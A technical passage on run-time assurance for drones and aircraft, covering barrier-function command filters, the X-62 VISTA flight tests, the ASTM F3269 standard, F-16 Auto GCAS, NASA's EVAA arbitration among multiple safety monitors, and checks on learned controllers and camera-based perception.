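A better function takes the drone's limits into account from the start. If the command is a vertical acceleration, h = 120 − z no longer works, because its rate of change depends on the climb rate and not directly on the command. For a drone climbing at v with a maximum deceleration of a, the designer can instead rearrange the earlier formula for the highest safe speed, v = √(2ad), with d as the distance to the ceiling:

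h = 2a(120 − z) − v²

The barrier condition becomes u ≤ −a + αh/(2v). With a = 3, α = 1 and a climb rate of 5 metres per second, the drone may still accelerate upwards at up to 0.5 metres per second squared at 110 metres. At 112 metres it must decelerate at 0.7 metres per second squared or more, and at 115.8 metres it must brake fully. Full braking satisfies the condition at every state in the safe set, so the optimisation always has a solution.

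### Using a backup manoeuvre to find the function

A valid h is much harder to write down for an aircraft that has to bank, pitch and turn within the limits of its controls. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to build h from a backup manoeuvre. During flight, the filter simulates the manoeuvre and takes the smallest margin along the path as h. The conditions on the path and its end are the same as in the reachability calculation.

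The filter can then apply the barrier condition to every point on the path, or it can use a simpler method and blend the two commands:

output = (1 − λ) × network's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−βh)

Here β is a positive constant, and λ stays at 1 if h falls below zero. With h in metres and β = 0.1 per metre, the backup's share of the command is under 1% at a margin of 50 metres, 37% at 10 metres and 100% at zero. If the network commands 30 degrees of left bank and the backup 45 degrees of right bank, the output at 10 metres is about 2 degrees left. Blending needs no optimisation, but its output is generally not the smallest safe change to the network's command.

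### The VISTA F-16 flights

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report five flights of a blending filter of this kind on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing control software. The team flew with the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. To the team's knowledge, these were the first flights of a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft to use a control strategy based on barrier functions.

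A human pilot flew every test. The VISTA can fly under an AI pilot, but the team did not use one. The filter, called Guardrails, received the pilot's commands for roll rate and for load factor (the g-force along the aircraft's vertical axis) and blended them with those of a backup, a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction was shorter. The team enforced three kinds of limit, separately and in combination:

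- **Load factor:** between 0.2 and 4 g.
- **Altitude:** between 18,700 and 22,700 feet.
- **Position:** on the permitted side of a straight geofence.

The pilot tried to break the limits Guardrails enforced. In one test, he flew straight at the geofence until Guardrails turned the aircraft parallel to it, then spent about 25 seconds trying to roll towards it. In another, he repeatedly tried to break a combination of limits for ten minutes. Singletary and colleagues report that all 14 test points succeeded and that the aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and on the permitted side of the geofence.

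The load factor did exceed its limits, by fractions of a g. For this limit, the team had capped the command at 4 g instead of using a barrier function. It assumed that the aircraft would approach the commanded value without overshooting, but the real aircraft overshot. Under F3269, with a predefined bound of 4 g, these overshoots would have counted as failures of the RTA system. The same flights could have passed if the team had capped the command lower and kept 4 g as the bound.

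There were other problems:

- When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as authority moved back and forth between pilot and backup. A more aggressive blend would have reduced this, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control near the limit.
- Guardrails intervened relatively far from the altitude floor, which cost usable airspace.
- The aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. Guardrails did not control airspeed, and the team had left the airspeed equation out of its model. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

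The speed loss is the most instructive of these for a safety case, because a filter protects only the limits it has been given. The flights are good evidence that the method can work on a fast aircraft with a hostile pilot, but weak evidence of how often it fails. Fourteen successes are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of nearly one in five. A network might also change its commands faster than a pilot can move the stick.

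### How the methods compare

| | Switch to a backup | Optimising filter | Blend with a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the network's command | Replaces all of it | Smallest change that satisfies the condition | Gradual, but often larger than necessary |
| Work at each time step | Check a threshold or simulate one manoeuvre | Solve an optimisation | Simulate one manoeuvre |
| What the aircraft model must predict | The backup manoeuvre | The effect of any command the filter may issue | The backup manoeuvre |
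| Several limits at once | Choose a suitable recovery | Find one command that satisfies them all | Find one manoeuvre that satisfies them all |

**Intrusiveness.** Hobbs and colleagues simulated a switch and an optimising filter on the same vehicle accelerating towards an obstacle. The switch went from full acceleration to full braking, while the filter eased off gradually and stayed slightly further from the edge of the safe set. Abrupt switching can wear out actuators and disturb passengers. A switch can still be unobtrusive if it acts late enough. The designers of the F-16's Auto GCAS measured when test pilots felt they had to pull up, and concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it started with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Pilots also liked the system's roll-and-pull manoeuvre because it matched their training.

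Smooth intervention matters less on a drone without passengers, and it can hide a fault. If a neural network repeatedly steers toward the geofence, switching to a backup controller produces an obvious series of takeovers, whereas a command filter may let the drone fly along the fence with little margin for a gust. The operator should therefore record how often and how strongly the filter changes commands.

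**Computing load.** An optimising filter that relies on a simulated backup must calculate how each point on the path would move if the current state changed. For a model with n variables, this brings the total to n + n² differential equations, according to Van Wijk and colleagues. The VISTA team's model had eight variables, so such a filter would have had to solve 72 equations along the path at every step, compared with eight for a blend. Van Wijk and colleagues also warn that certification requirements may rule out solving a large quadratic program in flight. They instead use a formula, which needs no numerical solver, to calculate the smallest λ that satisfies the barrier conditions. In a simulation of a vehicle pushing against a boundary, this method matched the full optimisation and avoided the oscillations of an ordinary blend.

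**Dependence on the model.** A switch needs an accurate prediction of one manoeuvre, which the company can fly repeatedly and measure, whereas an optimising filter needs an accurate model of how the aircraft will respond to any command the filter might issue. The designer can allow for errors in that model by requiring the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance within stated limits. If an updraught of up to 1 metre per second could lift the drone in the ceiling example, the highest permitted climb rate falls to α(120 − z) − 1. The filter then starts to act at 108 metres instead of 110, and in still air the drone levels off 2 metres below the ceiling. Errors in the measured state need a similar allowance, which *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) addresses.

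A command filter can weigh all its limits together, which helps when a drone nears a geofence and another aircraft at the same time. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), Molnar, Kannan and colleagues combined several such limits into one function and simulated an aircraft that avoided both the geofence and the other aircraft. They found that the function must be constructed carefully if the filter is to use roll as well as pitch and acceleration. Their safety guarantee also assumes unlimited controls. A designer can add control limits and relax the safety condition whenever the two conflict, but then the formal guarantee no longer holds.

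Such conflicts are realistic. In one VISTA test, the aircraft banked at 75 degrees to stay clear of the geofence. A level turn at that angle takes 3.9 g, so a 4 g limit leaves almost no margin for pulling up from the altitude floor. The aircraft has to reduce its bank first, which widens the turn towards the fence. If the filter detects the conflict too late, no command can satisfy all three limits. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a backup controller for cases where the optimisation finds no solution, so a design with a filter may also need a switch.

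**Ease of proof.** For a switch, the company has to show that the backup works from every state in which the monitor could select it. For a filter, it has to show that the assumptions of the underlying theorem hold for the real aircraft. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) sets out what this would take for a neural network behind an optimising filter, under the US military's airworthiness criteria. Its argument addresses two criteria and calls for 51 pieces of evidence, including proofs, reviews of the aircraft model, simulations and an analysis showing that the filter can satisfy all its barrier functions together. For one of the two, which concerns software's contribution to hazards, the argument covers only hazards that the filter's limits prevent. The paper gives no matching count for a switch, so the figure shows how much work a filter takes but not whether a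 switch would take less.

A filter is easy to justify for a limit as simple as the 120-metre ceiling, because its code only has to compare two numbers. When the drone can avoid a fence only by turning, a switch to a well-tested turn is usually easier to justify than a filter.

### Whether a filter fits F3269

Hobbs and colleagues write that the second edition of F3269 "opens the door" to filtering designs, but the standard never names such designs, and its requirements can be read in two ways.

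On a strict reading, a filter does not comply with F3269. RS-002 and RS-003 require the output to come from either the complex function or a recovery function, but a filter can blend the two. When λ is 0.5, half of the output comes from each. RF-001 allows a recovery function to accept only assured data from the input manager, but a filter needs the network's command, which is not assured. ASTM describes a route for that command through the input manager to the safety monitor, but none to a recovery function.

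On a more flexible reading, the filter is itself a recovery function:

1. The input manager checks the format and range of the network's command, then passes it unchanged to the monitor and the filter.
2. The monitor tests the command against the barrier condition.
3. If the command passes, the monitor selects the network.
4. If it fails, the monitor selects the filter, and the switch passes on the filter's complete output.

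The output now has one source at a time, even though the filter uses the network's command to calculate its own. The change of source is also smooth, as RTAS-004 requires, because an optimising filter's output equals the network's command when that command only just satisfies the condition. A blend fits less well because λ never quite reaches zero inside the safe set. The designer could select the network whenever λ is below 0.01, which would cause a jump of less than one degree in the earlier banking example.

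The weak point of this reading is the word "assured". The input manager can check a heading against other sensors, but a command has no true value to check it against. The applicant can reply that the standard defines the input manager's outputs as assured data, and that the filter does not rely on the command being sensible. The applicant should demonstrate the second point by feeding the filter the worst commands that pass the input checks. RF-002 also requires the filter to have an output ready when the monitor selects it, so the applicant needs a limit on the solver's running time and a conventional backup for when there is no solution.

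The flexible reading is closer to the standard's purpose, since ASTM expects users to tailor the architecture. Nagarajan and colleagues count bounding an algorithm's outputs as part of run-time assurance, and they say the revision aims to support multiple implementations. But an authority could reasonably insist on the strict reading, so the company should settle the question before it builds the filter.

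The company can also avoid the question by treating the network and the filter together as the complex function, and surrounding both with a conventional monitor, switch and backup. The safety case then takes no credit for the filter as protection, so the filter does not have to meet the assurance level of the proven parts. The filter can still reduce the number of takeovers, and so how reliable the backup must be. The company would have to measure that reduction and test the backup on the situations that the filter failed to prevent, which are likely to be the hardest ones.

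## Combining several monitors and recovery manoeuvres

A command filter can account for several limits in one calculation, but a design that switches to a backup needs a recovery manoeuvre for each hazard and a rule for choosing between them. The RTA system with the best service record needs no such rule because it uses one manoeuvre to avoid one hazard, collision with the ground.

### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

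Lockheed Martin, the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and NASA spent nearly three decades on Auto GCAS, which entered service on the F-16 in 2014. It protects pilots who are about to fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents.

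The system repeats these steps throughout a flight:

1. It reads the aircraft's position, speed and attitude.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, with an allowance for uncertainty.
3. It scans stored terrain data near that path and reduces them to a simplified profile.
4. It compares the path with the profile and works out how long the recovery can still wait.
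5. When no time is left, it takes control and flies the recovery.
6. It returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second. It loses 125 metres of height for each second it takes to roll level. The pull-up then follows an arc. One of the 5 g offsets the aircraft's weight, which leaves about 4 g to bend the path:

r = V² / (4g) = 250² / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,590 metres

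Levelling out from a 30-degree dive takes r(1 − cos 30°), or about 213 metres of height. With a one-second roll, the aircraft needs 338 metres above flat ground, plus an allowance for map and navigation errors. If it is upside down and needs two seconds to roll, it needs 463 metres. A monitor with one fixed trigger height would act unnecessarily early in the first case or too late in the second, so the system predicts the recovery each time.

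Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* credited Auto GCAS with saving nine lives by 2020. The latest published total is 13 pilots in 12 aircraft, reported by both Lockheed Martin and Hobbs and Li's *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023). The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes continuing upgrades but gives no newer count.

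Failures are harder to assess because the service totals count only saves, and no public count of missed recoveries or unnecessary pull-ups has been found. According to the U.S. Air Force, the test programme had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure by late 2010. If those recoveries were representative, the failure rate is below about one in 560, with 95% confidence. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of these fatal accidents, so even its developers do not expect it to prevent all of them.

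Auto GCAS protects a human pilot and, as Hobbs and Li point out, contains no machine learning. Its record is therefore evidence that the monitor and recovery manoeuvre work when trained pilots rarely need them. A neural network might fly toward the ground far more often, and from attitudes a pilot would rarely reach.

The designers also ranked their requirements in an order that suits a crewed fighter: "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". On a drone, interference harms only the mission, so a designer could reasonably rank preventing collisions above avoiding interference. When there are several hazards, the designer also has to rank the possible collisions against each other.

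### Why NASA chose several small monitors

An autonomous aircraft has to avoid other aircraft and closed airspace as well as the ground, and find somewhere to land if its engine fails. Using a single monitor for all of this would defeat the purpose of RTA. Mark Skoog, who led NASA's work on the problem, explained in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021) that such a monitor would become as difficult to certify as an artificial intelligence system.

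NASA's alternative is the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), a software framework that runs a separate monitor for each hazard. In *Traveler Trustworthy Autonomy*, Skoog limits each module to a single safety function and compares this to the way pilots scan, checking the ground and then the traffic instead of solving everything at once. Developers can verify each monitor against a short specification and add or remove one without rewriting the rest.

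Hook and Skoog list four departures from the architecture that the 2017 edition of F3269 illustrated:

| F3269-17 | EVAA | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| One safety monitor | Several monitors, each for one task | Keep each monitor easy to verify |
| Input manager | Integrity manager | Check the health of the system as well as its data |
| One switch | Two switches | Keep the monitors working in an emergency |
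| One recovery controller | Manoeuvre requests, a "command coupler" and an existing autopilot | Reuse the monitors on different aircraft |

The integrity manager includes checks on monitor persistence and mission progress. These could reveal faults that sensor data checks would miss, such as a monitor that holds control for minutes while the aircraft gets no safer.

If the engine fails, for example, the second switch can replace the mission's guidance with guidance towards an emergency landing site, while the other monitors can still intervene during the descent. The designer must also decide when the ground monitor should stop intervening, because an unmodified one would treat the landing as a collision.

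Splitting the recovery controller makes the monitors portable between aircraft, because a monitor requests a manoeuvre and the coupler translates the request into commands for the particular aircraft's autopilot. But this makes the autopilot part of every recovery, so under F3269 it needs the same assurance as the rest of the protection, which a cheap commercial autopilot may not have.

Reusing code causes a similar problem. Skoog told Aviation Week that the latest version of EVAA used the same code to avoid aircraft, terrain, obstacles and airspace boundaries. This gives developers less code to verify, but one mistake in it could disable all four protections at once, so a safety case would be wrong to count those monitors as independent.

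### The "moral compass"

Two monitors may select opposite manoeuvres, for example when the traffic monitor selects a turn towards a mountain. EVAA resolves such conflicts with a function that NASA calls the moral compass. Each monitor uses a common set of "rules of behaviour" to estimate the consequence of being denied control, and the compass gives control to the monitor with the highest estimate. Because the compass only compares these estimates, the ethical choices are in the rules used to produce them.

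According to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, the rules put human safety first, then property, then the mission. EVAA may therefore destroy the drone to avoid a crewed aircraft. Skoog, in *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, shows how this works for three monitors on a drone:

- **Air collision avoidance:** loss of life.
- **Ground collision avoidance:** loss of property.
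- **Keeping a normal distance from traffic:** a lapse in behaviour.

The ground monitor therefore takes priority over keeping the normal distance from traffic, but not over avoiding an imminent mid-air collision. On an aircraft with passengers, hitting the ground would also kill people, so the ranking would have to change.

NASA deliberately did not fix the weights, so that a regulator or another responsible authority could set them. This is sensible, but it makes the weights part of the safety case, so the applicant has to justify them and validate every set the aircraft may use. The rules should account for likelihood as well as severity. If they ranked hazards by severity alone, a very small chance of hitting a crewed aircraft would outrank a certain crash into a hillside.

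### What NASA flew and what it simulated

NASA began flight tests of EVAA on a small drone in May 2017. One aim was to see how the monitors would interact if they were not integrated. Skoog describes a test in which control passed between the route follower, the geofence and ground avoidance near a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle. The account does not give the number of conflicts or a success rate, so it is evidence that the mechanism can work in flight but not of how reliable it is.

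The next aircraft was the HQ-90, a drone of about 52 kilograms that takes off vertically and cruises on wings. NASA planned to introduce EVAA in four stages:

1. EVAA receives sensor data but controls nothing.
2. An operator triggers each avoidance manoeuvre with a switch, and the team measures how much room it takes.
3. EVAA avoids the ground and other aircraft automatically.
4. The team adds the remaining monitors, including the geofence and forced landing.

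The pandemic interrupted this plan just before the stage-two flights. NASA's *Research, Technology, and Engineering Report* (2021) records basic functional flights of the modified HQ-90, but the team evaluated the monitors in simulation, over extreme terrain and in varied weather. In a later account, NASA confirmed that the team had not completed the flight tests. It reported that the simulated system avoided mid-air collisions at a rate "greatly exceeding" the standards then under consideration for small drones, and that its forced landings in rural and wilderness areas were at least as safe as those of a human pilot with the drone in sight.

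*Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021) adds that EVAA resolved conflicts between simultaneous hazards in these simulations. None of these accounts gives a failure rate for arbitration, which the HQ-90 flights did not test. NASA also flew EVAA's ground avoidance on a Cozy, a light piloted aeroplane, in late 2021, but testing ground avoidance alone provides little evidence about how monitors share control.

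### A fence and a hillside

The fixed-wing drone from the geofence calculation shows how two correct monitors can cause an accident. It flies at 30 metres per second, turns with a radius of 92 metres and has a trigger threshold 151 metres inside the fence. Suppose it is heading due north, straight at the fence, in calm air. A hillside to the east reaches the drone's height 110 metres from its track, and the land to the west is flat.

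When both directions are equally short, the turn-back function turns right, towards the hill. The ground monitor acts at the last safe moment, like Auto GCAS, and its recovery turns the drone left until it flies parallel to the hillside. Each recovery starts with the same 1.8-second delay, which the calculation treats as straight flight.

1. **0 seconds:** The drone crosses the threshold, and the fence monitor selects the right turn. The ground ahead is flat, so the ground monitor detects no danger.
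2. **1.8 seconds:** The turn begins, 97 metres from the fence.
3. **4.5 seconds:** The drone has turned 51 degrees and is 26 metres from the fence. To miss the hill, it must start its left turn now. To stay inside the fence, it must keep turning right.
4. **The decision:** The arbitrator, which is F3269's name for the function that resolves such conflicts, has to choose one of the two.

If a motorway lies beyond the fence, crossing the fence could kill someone, while a crash on the hillside would destroy only the drone. The fence monitor therefore keeps control, and the drone hits the hill less than three seconds later. If the land beyond the fence is empty, the ground monitor takes over. The drone then crosses the fence in just over a second and is about 80 metres outside by the time it is flying parallel to the hillside, still heading away from the field.

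The RTA system can fail even if the arbitrator makes the right choice in both cases. A left turn at the start would have kept the drone inside the fence and clear of the hill. But the fence monitor had no terrain data to show that left was better, and nothing triggered the ground monitor until the right turn was under way.

One remedy is to check each possible manoeuvre against every limit before starting it. NASA's improved ground avoidance system already compares directions. In one simulated flight, its display showed that terrain blocked the way ahead and to the right but a left turn was clear. Skoog's diagram of EVAA's second phase also includes a path for monitors to report "non-viable" manoeuvres. If the ground monitor had ruled out the right turn at zero seconds, the system could have selected the left one.

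When the ground monitor has to predict manoeuvres that belong to other monitors, the system loses some of the simplicity that justified separate monitors. An error in the terrain data can then affect how the drone responds to a geofence.

### What F3269 requires of the arbitrator

The second edition of F3269 requires any design with more than one monitor to include an arbitrator that evaluates each monitor's recommendation and selects the appropriate recovery function, so that the switch still receives only one selection. If several recovery functions are available, the designer also needs a priority scheme for choosing between them. A function counts as available only if it is both operational and applicable, so a working parachute is unavailable when the aircraft is too low for it to open.

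ASTM suggests, as one possible scheme, choosing the recovery with the lowest-risk outcome. This can give a different answer from the moral compass, although the two sound similar. At zero seconds in the example, only the fence monitor requests control, so the compass grants it and the drone turns right. A scheme that compared the outcomes of a left and a right turn would choose left. When hazards are close together, comparing outcomes is safer but needs better predictions.

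F3269 allows several independent RTA systems only if they do not compete to supply the same output. Separate systems for the geofence and for ground avoidance would both command the ailerons, so a designer cannot avoid arbitration by splitting them.

The standard leaves most of the other decisions to the designer, including how to rank hazards, how to resolve ties and how much information monitors should share. It advises against frequent switching between the complex function and the recovery functions, but two recovery functions can also alternate, and the drone may then complete neither manoeuvre. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the committee required clear priority logic without prescribing an implementation. They credit work on EVAA with influencing these requirements and call for more research on arbitration.

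### Why separate proofs are not enough

The separate proofs that the geofence and ground avoidance work are normally valid only if each recovery, once started, runs to the end. An arbitrator can interrupt either recovery, so neither proof applies to the combined system without further work.

The safe sets show the same gap. Let F be the states from which the turn-back function keeps the drone inside the fence, and G the states from which ground avoidance keeps it off the hill. At 4.5 seconds the drone is in F ∩ G, but neither recovery satisfies both limits. The designer must derive the trigger thresholds from a smaller set, the states from which a single manoeuvre, or a planned sequence of them, keeps the drone within every limit. F3269's coverage formula would not reveal the problem, because a working monitor and a working recovery exist throughout.

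False alarms also become more dangerous with several monitors, because a false alarm can override a correct one, whereas a drone with one monitor usually loses only part of its mission. If the traffic monitor mistakes a bird for a crewed aircraft, its alarm takes priority over the ground monitor's because it signals a possible loss of life, and the drone may be steered into the hill. False alarms also become more frequent. Eight monitors that each produce one per 100 flight hours would together interrupt the drone about every 12 flight hours.

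The number of combinations grows quickly too. Eight monitors form 28 pairs and 56 groups of three, and the timing within each group matters, as the hillside example shows. The test team can search for conflicts in simulation by placing hazards close together and varying the order in which they appear. The tests should include false alarms and failed sensors, particularly sensors that several monitors share. For instance, a satellite navigation error could shift the drone's estimated position relative to both the fence and the hill.

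The applicant can also rule out some conflicts through operating limits. A half-turn to the right moves the drone two turn radii, or 184 metres, to the east. If the approved area keeps the drone at least that distance, plus a margin for wind and position error, from any terrain that reaches its height, the turn away from the fence cannot hit a hillside. For a small drone with plenty of flat land, moving the fence would be much easier than proving that an arbitrator always makes a safe choice.

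## Putting a learned component under a run-time monitor

The monitors described so far check a neural network that issues commands. Ordinary sensors are enough for this, because a bad command soon causes a steep bank, a change of speed or a shrinking distance to the fence. A network that examines camera images and reports that a landing spot is clear of people is harder to check, because the drone's gyroscopes and airspeed sensor give the same readings whether the report is true or false. To check the report, a monitor needs another source of information about the ground below.

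Nagarajan and colleagues write that designers can apply the F3269 architecture largely unchanged to a sensor fusion algorithm, a neural flight controller or an actuation system. But the monitor is much harder to build for perception. The hazard also matters as much as the type of network, because a position monitor that keeps the crop drone inside the fence cannot detect a tree in its path.

### Learned controllers in the standard

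Two of the worked examples in F3269's second edition have learned controllers. Mike Vukas of the FAA contributed the machine-learning autopilot that has the pilot as a second backup. It keeps learning in flight. Suresh Kannan contributed the other example, a simplified version of the system that has flown an experimental aircraft for two decades. Its network learns how the real aircraft differs from the designers' model, and a human safety pilot is the recovery function.

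Suppose the model predicts that each degree of aileron gives a roll acceleration of 10 degrees per second squared. To get 30, the controller moves the ailerons by 3 degrees. If damage has reduced their effect by 40%, the aircraft reaches only 18. The network learns from the shortfall and increases the movement to 5 degrees, which gives the intended 30.

A faulty sensor can look the same to the network. If the aircraft is healthy but the sensor reads 40% too low, the network makes the same correction and the aircraft rolls at 50 instead of 30. A monitor using the same sensor would read 30 and detect nothing wrong. The input manager therefore needs a second measurement of the roll, even though ordinary sensors can detect the hazard.

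Adaptation causes two more problems for the safety case. The monitor's limits stay valid as the network changes, but the intervention rate may not, because the company measured it with earlier weights. The recovery function may also be a fixed controller designed for an undamaged aircraft. If damage lengthens the roll in the earlier geofence example from 1.4 to 1.8 seconds, the drone needs another 12 metres to turn back.

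Between 2006 and 2008, NASA tested a controller with a neural network that learned in flight, according to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026). The project raised concerns about unpredictable behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions. In 2009, NASA began another project to make adaptive controllers more intuitive and validate them thoroughly. Freezing the network's weights avoids these problems, but the controller then loses the ability to compensate for damage.

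More recent work combines a frozen network with a conventional controller. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) reports 1,000 simulated flights from random starting speeds, angles and rotation rates. On average, two of the three controlled quantities ended within about 0.02 degrees of their targets. These flights used a fully trained network, so they are better evidence of how well the combination flies than of how well it limits the effects of a bad network. In another phase, the researchers added the conventional controller to a partly trained network, which is closer to the test that a safety case needs.

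In 2023, Hobbs and Li considered RTA the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers until engineers can prove enough about neural networks directly. Their judgement is easiest to support for limits such as altitude and position, which a monitor can measure without relying on the network.

### Accidents in which no part fails

A learned controller can be unsafe even with a reliable monitor and a reliable backup if they interact badly with the rest of the aircraft. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, looked for such interactions in a hypothetical flight test called "Have Leash". A network trained by reinforcement learning would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted leader. To their knowledge, nobody had applied this kind of hazard analysis to a neural controller with RTA before.

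The STPA method starts with a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every signal in the diagram, analysts ask how it could be dangerous if it is sent in the wrong situation, is missing, lasts too long or not long enough, or comes too early or too late. They then work out how each dangerous case could arise and write a requirement to prevent it. This analysis can reveal design errors and human mistakes as well as broken parts.

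The wingman would have three layers of protection. A command filter would prevent collisions with the leader and keep the aircraft inside a geofence. The test aircraft's own envelope monitor would disconnect both the network and the filter if a quantity such as speed or angle of attack left its permitted range. A safety pilot on board could take over at any time. The table gives five of the scenarios, with an illustrative figure for the first.

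| Scenario | Possible result | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The filter sends a speed in feet per second, but the next part expects knots. | A command for 500 feet per second (296 knots) becomes 500 knots. | Make the units and data format match. |
| The filter and the part that receives its commands lose synchronisation, or the filter's calculation overruns. | A correct command arrives too late. | Use a common clock, and leave spare time in each calculation cycle. |
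| The crew turns the filter off, then on again when the aircraft is already too close to the leader. | The filter may have no safe command to send. | Check the limits and warn the crew before they turn it on. |
| The filter's manoeuvre exceeds the envelope monitor's limits. | The envelope monitor disconnects the filter as well as the network. | Design the filter to work throughout those limits and stay inside them. |
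| The filter steers clear of the leader but into its jet wash. | The aircraft may lose control. | Have the safety pilot watch for it. |

All of these scenarios can happen without the network misbehaving. The third involves a command filter. A proof about such a filter normally assumes a starting state inside the safe set, so it does not apply if the crew turns the filter on outside that set. In the fourth, two protections conflict, even though each could pass its own tests.

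A filter can also leave a limit unenforced. Hobbs and colleagues list avoiding jet wash as a "soft" constraint, which the designers would use in training but not in the filter. The network would learn to stay at least 50 feet from the path the leader had flown in the previous 60 seconds, but the filter could still override the network and steer the aircraft into the wash. The researchers therefore require the pilot to know what the filter does not protect against.

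The researchers analyzed on paper a system that did not yet exist, and they describe their requirements as early work. Their analysis can help a company find hazards, but it does not estimate how often they would occur. It also relies on the safety pilot to deal with several hazards, including sensor errors, which the pilot can notice by looking out of the window. A company building an aircraft without a pilot should go through such a list and find another remedy for each hazard that depends on the pilot.

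### Training with RTA switched on

One proposed requirement covers training, for which Hobbs and colleagues recommend penalising the network for unsafe behaviour, keeping RTA switched on, or both. RTA can prevent crashes while the network is still learning, but the network may come to rely on it.

Suppose a network commands a spacecraft to approach a docking port too fast, the backup controller brakes, and the spacecraft docks safely. In the simplest training arrangement, the data pair the reward with the network's command, although the backup's command produced the result, so training can reward the network for flying too fast.

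For *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 networks to test this and other effects. The tasks were keeping a pendulum upright and docking a simulated spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The team repeated each arrangement with ten random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in training, and tested every finished network 100 times, with RTA on and off.

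The table shows the average success rates for one training algorithm, with RTA that switched to a backup after simulating its path. Some networks received a small penalty each time the RTA intervened.

| Task | Penalty in training | Success with RTA on | Success with RTA off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
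| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues found that networks sometimes become dependent on the monitor. In two-dimensional docking, the penalty reduced the drop from 58 percentage points to 27. Networks trained the same way also differed depending on the random seed, so a company that finds no dependence in one network has to repeat the test after retraining.

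The most consistent method was to train without RTA and penalise the network for breaking the safety limits. This is practical in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. If the training itself has to be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend RTA with a penalty for interventions. They had the best results with a switch that used a safe set calculated in advance. A switch doesn't intervene until the last moment, so the network can explore more. A command filter intervenes earlier, which led to faster initial success but slower learning overall. Command filters may therefore be worse for training, even though they are smoother in flight.

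*Learning When to Act* (2026) treats reliance on the protection as useful. Its network chooses both a command and how long to wait before the next one. The network needed 1.27 to 1.84 times fewer control steps with RTA than without it, because RTA made long waits safe. But when the researchers fixed the waiting time in the pendulum task, RTA acted on 80.6% of the steps and the system behaved much like a conventional controller. A success rate for the whole system would not show how little the network contributed.

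A network's dependence on RTA matters even if the aircraft never flies without it. Suppose the crop drone's network has learned to rely on RTA to turn the drone at the end of every row. At 60 rows an hour, RTA has to intervene 6,000 times as often as it would for a network that needs it once in 100 hours, so each intervention has to be 6,000 times less likely to fail to keep the same failure rate. The company should therefore test the network in simulation with RTA off, and count the interventions with RTA on.

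### Learned vision on the taxiway

With funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency, Collins Aerospace and its partners built a detailed perception example around a Boeing taxiing system. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the design, which follows the 2017 edition of F3269. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline of a runway or taxiway, and the steering relies on that estimate. The protection must keep the aircraft on the pavement without stopping it on the runway unnecessarily.

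Three monitors estimate the same distance by conventional methods:

- **Satellite navigation:** The preferred monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time.
- **Computer vision:** A conventional program looks for the edges and pattern of the centreline. It takes over if the satellite signal is missing or less accurate, and can also correct the satellite estimate.
- **Inertial sensors:** When neither of the others is available, a third monitor calculates the movement from measured accelerations, starting from the last good estimate.

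The inertial monitor comes last because its errors grow quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the position estimate off by half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. A velocity error of 0.05 metres per second adds only 3 metres in a minute.

The protection predicts where the aircraft would stop, then selects normal speed, slow speed or a halt. An aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second, 2 metres from the edge and heading 5 degrees towards it, needs 25 metres to stop if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It would move 2.2 metres sideways in that distance and leave the pavement. At 5 metres per second, it would need about 6 metres to stop and move only half a metre sideways. Slowing down early can therefore avoid a halt, and gives the network and monitors time to improve their estimates.

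To test the design, the team deliberately trained the network poorly. They trained one version only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe in both demonstrations. Cofer doesn't report the number of runs or a failure rate, so the results support the design but don't show how reliable it is.

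The task also had an unusually simple recovery, because an aircraft on a taxiway can stop and wait. An aircraft that loses sight of the runway just before landing has to climb away safely, which a small drone with a nearly empty battery may not be able to do.

### The collision-avoidance network

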